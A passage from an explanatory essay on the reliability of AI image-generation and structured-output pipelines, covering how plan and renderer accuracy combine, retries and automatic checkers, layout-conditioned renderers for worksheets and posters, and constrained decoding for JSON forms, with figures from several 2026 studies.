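If a plan is right with probability p and the renderer follows it correctly with probability q, the output is right with probability of about p × q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, that is 56%. Perfect inspection of the plan would raise p to 1 but the result only to 70%, because it doesn't improve the renderer. Errors accumulate in longer pipelines. If each of four stages carries the plan over correctly 90% of the time, about 66% of the outputs are right (0.9⁴).

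The arithmetic pictures in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* illustrate this ceiling. In one pipeline it tests, GPT-4o writes a layout and a diffusion model draws the picture. The researchers first improved the planning prompt, then added a rule check that could return a faulty layout up to twice. The table shows how often the number of objects was right in 300 test cases.

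| | Correct layouts | Correct pictures | Pictures ÷ layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 58.3% | 22.4% | 0.38 |
| Better planning prompt | 73.0% | 26.7% | 0.37 |
| Better prompt and rule check | 79.0% | 26.7% | 0.34 |

The last column estimates q, assuming that a wrong layout never leads to a correct picture. Even perfect layouts would therefore produce the right number of objects only 34% to 38% of the time. The rule check improved the layouts but not the object counts in the pictures, perhaps because the repaired layouts were crowded and so harder to draw. The program still rendered the 21% of layouts that had the wrong count after the retries, so the check wasn't a hard rule. A drawing program given the correct specification got 98.3% of its pictures right, so its q is close to 1.

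Users can also retry until they get a correct image. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, this takes 1/s attempts on average. At the rates from the teacher study, that is about 8.2 attempts with prompts (90/11), 1.7 with layouts (117/70) and 1.02 with the drawing tool (93/91).

A tool that fails on a problem once is likely to fail on it again, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose a tool succeeds 22% of the time on half of the problems and 2% of the time on the other half. The average rate is 12%, which would mean about eight attempts per problem if every problem were equally hard. But the easy problems would take about 4.5 attempts each and the hard ones 50, for an average of about 27. Teachers also change their prompts and layouts between attempts, which may help or hurt.

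The work per attempt also differs between tools. The teacher may spend time moving icons during the 1.02 attempts with the drawing tool, while each attempt with the layout tool involves checking both a layout and a picture. All three rates measure only whether the number of objects is right, so a picture counted as correct may still be confusing or ugly.

The product p × q is also only approximate, because a renderer that reads the prompt as well as the plan can sometimes correct a faulty plan. *Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, an image generator that writes a layout before drawing. On difficult prompts about positions, an AI judge scored the larger version's layouts 84.3 out of 100 and its finished pictures 91.2. Users can also raise q by choosing a plan that is easy to render, such as one that leaves plenty of space between cupcakes.

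### Can a program pick out the correct picture?

Trying again works only if there is a way to recognize a correct result. For the arithmetic pictures, a program can do this by detecting the objects and checking their number and grouping. On 300 pictures, its results matched the judgments of two researchers 98% of the time.

Even such a small error rate matters when most pictures are wrong. Suppose a checker misjudges 2% of good pictures and 2% of bad ones. If 12% of the pictures are right, it accepts

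- 0.12 × 0.98 = 11.8% of all pictures correctly
- 0.88 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all pictures by mistake

About 13% of the accepted pictures would then be wrong. If 60% of the pictures are right before checking, only about 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. Automatic checking is therefore useful when the generator is already fairly reliable, but it does not make up for an unreliable one.

### Plans, checks and renderers that work together

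An approved layout is useful only if the renderer follows it, so inspection works best with a conditioned renderer. ATLAS, for example, reasons about the request in words and writes a layout, which the user can inspect or edit, then draws the picture from all of this. In the last phase of training, the model generates 16 pictures for each layout. A detector finds the objects in them, and pictures whose objects match the layout's boxes earn a higher reward.

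Its plans still contain errors. Liu and colleagues also used a rule-based program to test whether each layout contained the requested objects in the right arrangement. The larger version scored 73.9% on the difficult prompts, or 64.4% without the reasoning. A developer could run a similar check before rendering and send faulty layouts back, if another program can reliably turn the prompt into a list of objects and relations.

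Some useful rules don't depend on the prompt. *One Figure, Every Canvas* (2026) describes a system that rearranges flowcharts to fit a new format. The new layout must keep every block inside the canvas, add no overlaps between blocks at the same level, and preserve every connection in the original. The system sends any violations to a second model, which reviews the layout. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a workflow that writes a design as code, opens it in a browser and checks for problems such as overflowing elements. A vision-language model then reviews a screenshot, and the system repairs only the faulty part of the code.

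These checks can also catch mistakes that users introduce when they edit a layout. *Beyond Instruction-Driven Editing* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest example, PROS, a tool for improving scientific posters. A user can request a change, or ask PROS to look for problems and then choose which ones to fix. PROS makes each change on a copy of the poster and shows a preview. It checks for colliding objects, overflowing text and anything that extends beyond the page, and does so again after each accepted edit. On posters without a regular structure, it doesn't let the user accept a version with a new collision.

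The researchers operated PROS themselves, so the results don't show how it would work for other people. They resolved 87.6% of the 876 problems they had chosen to fix, but a poster can pass every geometric check and still become harder to read. An AI judge compared the relevant parts of the original and final posters without being told which was which, and rated 14.8% of them worse than before.

In the teacher study, people did most of the checking by eye, and Li and colleagues recommend adding automatic consistency checks. For the cupcake problem, the program could rerun the rule on trays and boxes after every edit and warn the teacher about a deleted cupcake before the image model generates the picture.

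### Making a finished picture editable

The designs above settle the structure before they produce a picture. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SKETCH-PLOT*, do the reverse for diagrams in academic papers. Their tool, sketch-plot, works as follows:

1. An image model generates the whole figure from a prompt.
2. A vision-language model proposes between three and ten labelled regions, such as a header or a row of boxes. A program resolves overlaps and fills the gaps, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one piece. The user can correct the borders.
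3. The user selects a piece and describes a change. An image model redraws that piece, and the program pastes it back without altering any pixels elsewhere.
4. For finer control, the program converts a piece into vector graphics, in which the user can edit text, lines and colours directly.

Users do only the steps they need. Someone who wants a different icon can stop after the third step, while someone correcting a label can convert just that label's piece and type the right word. The tool combines a generator that can draw almost anything with a hard rule that protects the rest of the figure. As with other locked areas, the protected parts may not match the new content, for example when an arrow crosses the border between two pieces.

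Only three people took part in the user study. Each made a figure about their own research in a session of about 40 minutes. They gave the tool 5 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.33 for the conversion to vector graphics, which still had difficulty with complex icons and dense areas. Participants asked for an undo function and a way to split pieces further. The study had no comparison tool, so it can't show whether sketch-plot saves time or leads to better figures.

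### A worksheet picture

A worksheet must show the right number of objects, and its style matters less. The best approach is to have a language model write a structured plan, a teacher check it and a conventional program draw it. Because q is close to 1, almost every correction the teacher makes to the plan appears in the picture.

The main weakness of such programs is that they can draw only the icons in their library. In the extended version of Math2Visual, Maduranga and colleagues use an image model to create missing icons. If the library has no dolphin, the image model generates a single dolphin on a white background, and a program cuts it out and converts it into a reusable icon. The drawing program then makes as many copies as the problem requires, so the image model doesn't have to generate the right number of dolphins.

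The plan itself can still be wrong. On the three problem types that Maduranga and colleagues added, the best language model scored between 94% and 96% on a measure of plan accuracy. A rule can check that the plan is complete and that the picture matches it. The teacher is more useful comparing the plan with the word problem, because a program that could reliably make that comparison would also have written the right plan.

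A teacher who wants a realistic picture needs an image model. The next best option is to edit a layout, generate several pictures from it with a renderer trained to follow layouts, and use a program to count the objects in each. The teacher should still check the count.

### A poster

The parts of a poster have different requirements. The date and company name must be exactly right, and the logo must not change. The background can take many forms, and the user may not know which they want until they see it.

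Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Composing*, address this with Compo, which combines an editable layout with a conditioned renderer. The user marks areas on a canvas and decides what each one should contain:

- an object described in words
- a person or product from a reference photograph, which may appear in a new pose
- an exact piece of text
- part of an image that should keep its shape and position

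An AI agent can also fill in the canvas from a short request. Compo then generates the poster from the canvas and the accompanying descriptions.

The team adapted two existing image-editing models to this format, first with about 200,000 automatically generated examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct text, matching objects and accurate placement. The adapted models scored 0.940 and 0.868 on a measure of whether text was exactly right, compared with 0.329 for the best earlier poster model. One of the two had scored 0.055 before the adaptation.

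The gap is partly due to the test. Wang, Wei and colleagues made the 500 test cases with the same process as the training examples, so only Compo had been trained on this kind of canvas. The test also supplied a correct canvas each time, so the scores measure q, how well the model follows a canvas, but not how often a user or an agent would fill one in correctly.

Even at 0.940, some posters would have wrong text. A conventional program can avoid this by adding the text itself. *Any2Poster* (2026) describes a system that writes all the text with HTML and CSS, the code used for web pages, and keeps the illustrations separate. A user can then correct a date without regenerating anything else.

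Text added after an image is generated can look unrelated to the picture. *Mise-en-Scène* (2026) addresses this by having a diffusion model first draft the whole design, including text and logos. A vision-language model then finds each element in the draft, and a program puts the original text or logo in the same place. The diffusion model chooses the arrangement based on the whole picture, but its spelling mistakes don't reach the final version. If the vision-language model locates an element incorrectly, the program will still put it in the wrong place, though a check for overlaps could often catch this.

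A sensible process for most posters would be to try a few rough drafts, settle the layout on a canvas, generate the illustrations with a conditioned model, and add the text and logos with a program. Rule-based checks can then detect overflow and overlapping elements before a person approves the result. A designer who wants letters made of leaves or smoke has to generate the lettering with the image model and proofread it.

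### A machine-readable form

A hard rule on the format is the obvious starting point when another program will read the output, such as an invoice in JSON. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. All outputs had a valid format with constrained decoding, compared with 78.6% to 100%, depending on the model, without it.

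Enforcing the format can add little time. One of the two tools in the test prepared each format in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. The other took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a format and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

The rule also corrected some of the content. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and once the program required numbers, the prices were right. But the rule couldn't supply a step that the model had left out. One task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model produced only the search. This output was still valid because the format required at least one action.

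A developer could require two actions, but this might not solve the problem. Another small model produced both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a strict format can turn a visible failure into a valid but wrong result, and recommends measuring how often this happens. For example, a valid file with the wrong price may go straight into the accounts without the error message that an invalid file would produce.

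Larger models have the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from articles, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the required format 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. Because one wrong value makes a whole answer incorrect, 46.9% of its answers were completely correct. The best score for individual values was 83.0% for articles, 67.2% for scanned documents and 23.7% for meetings.

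The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong if the correct answer was "American", as did correct items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Newer models may do better. Their company's own model is in the ranking, but the gap between valid and correct answers appears across the whole list.

A reliable form therefore needs more than a format rule. The model can write a free draft before the constrained version, and a developer who always uses the same form can train the model for it. Further rules can test the values against each other, for example by checking that invoice items add up to the total. A person can then compare the important values that these rules don't cover with the passages they came from. The person doesn't need to review the brackets and field names, because the program already guarantees them.
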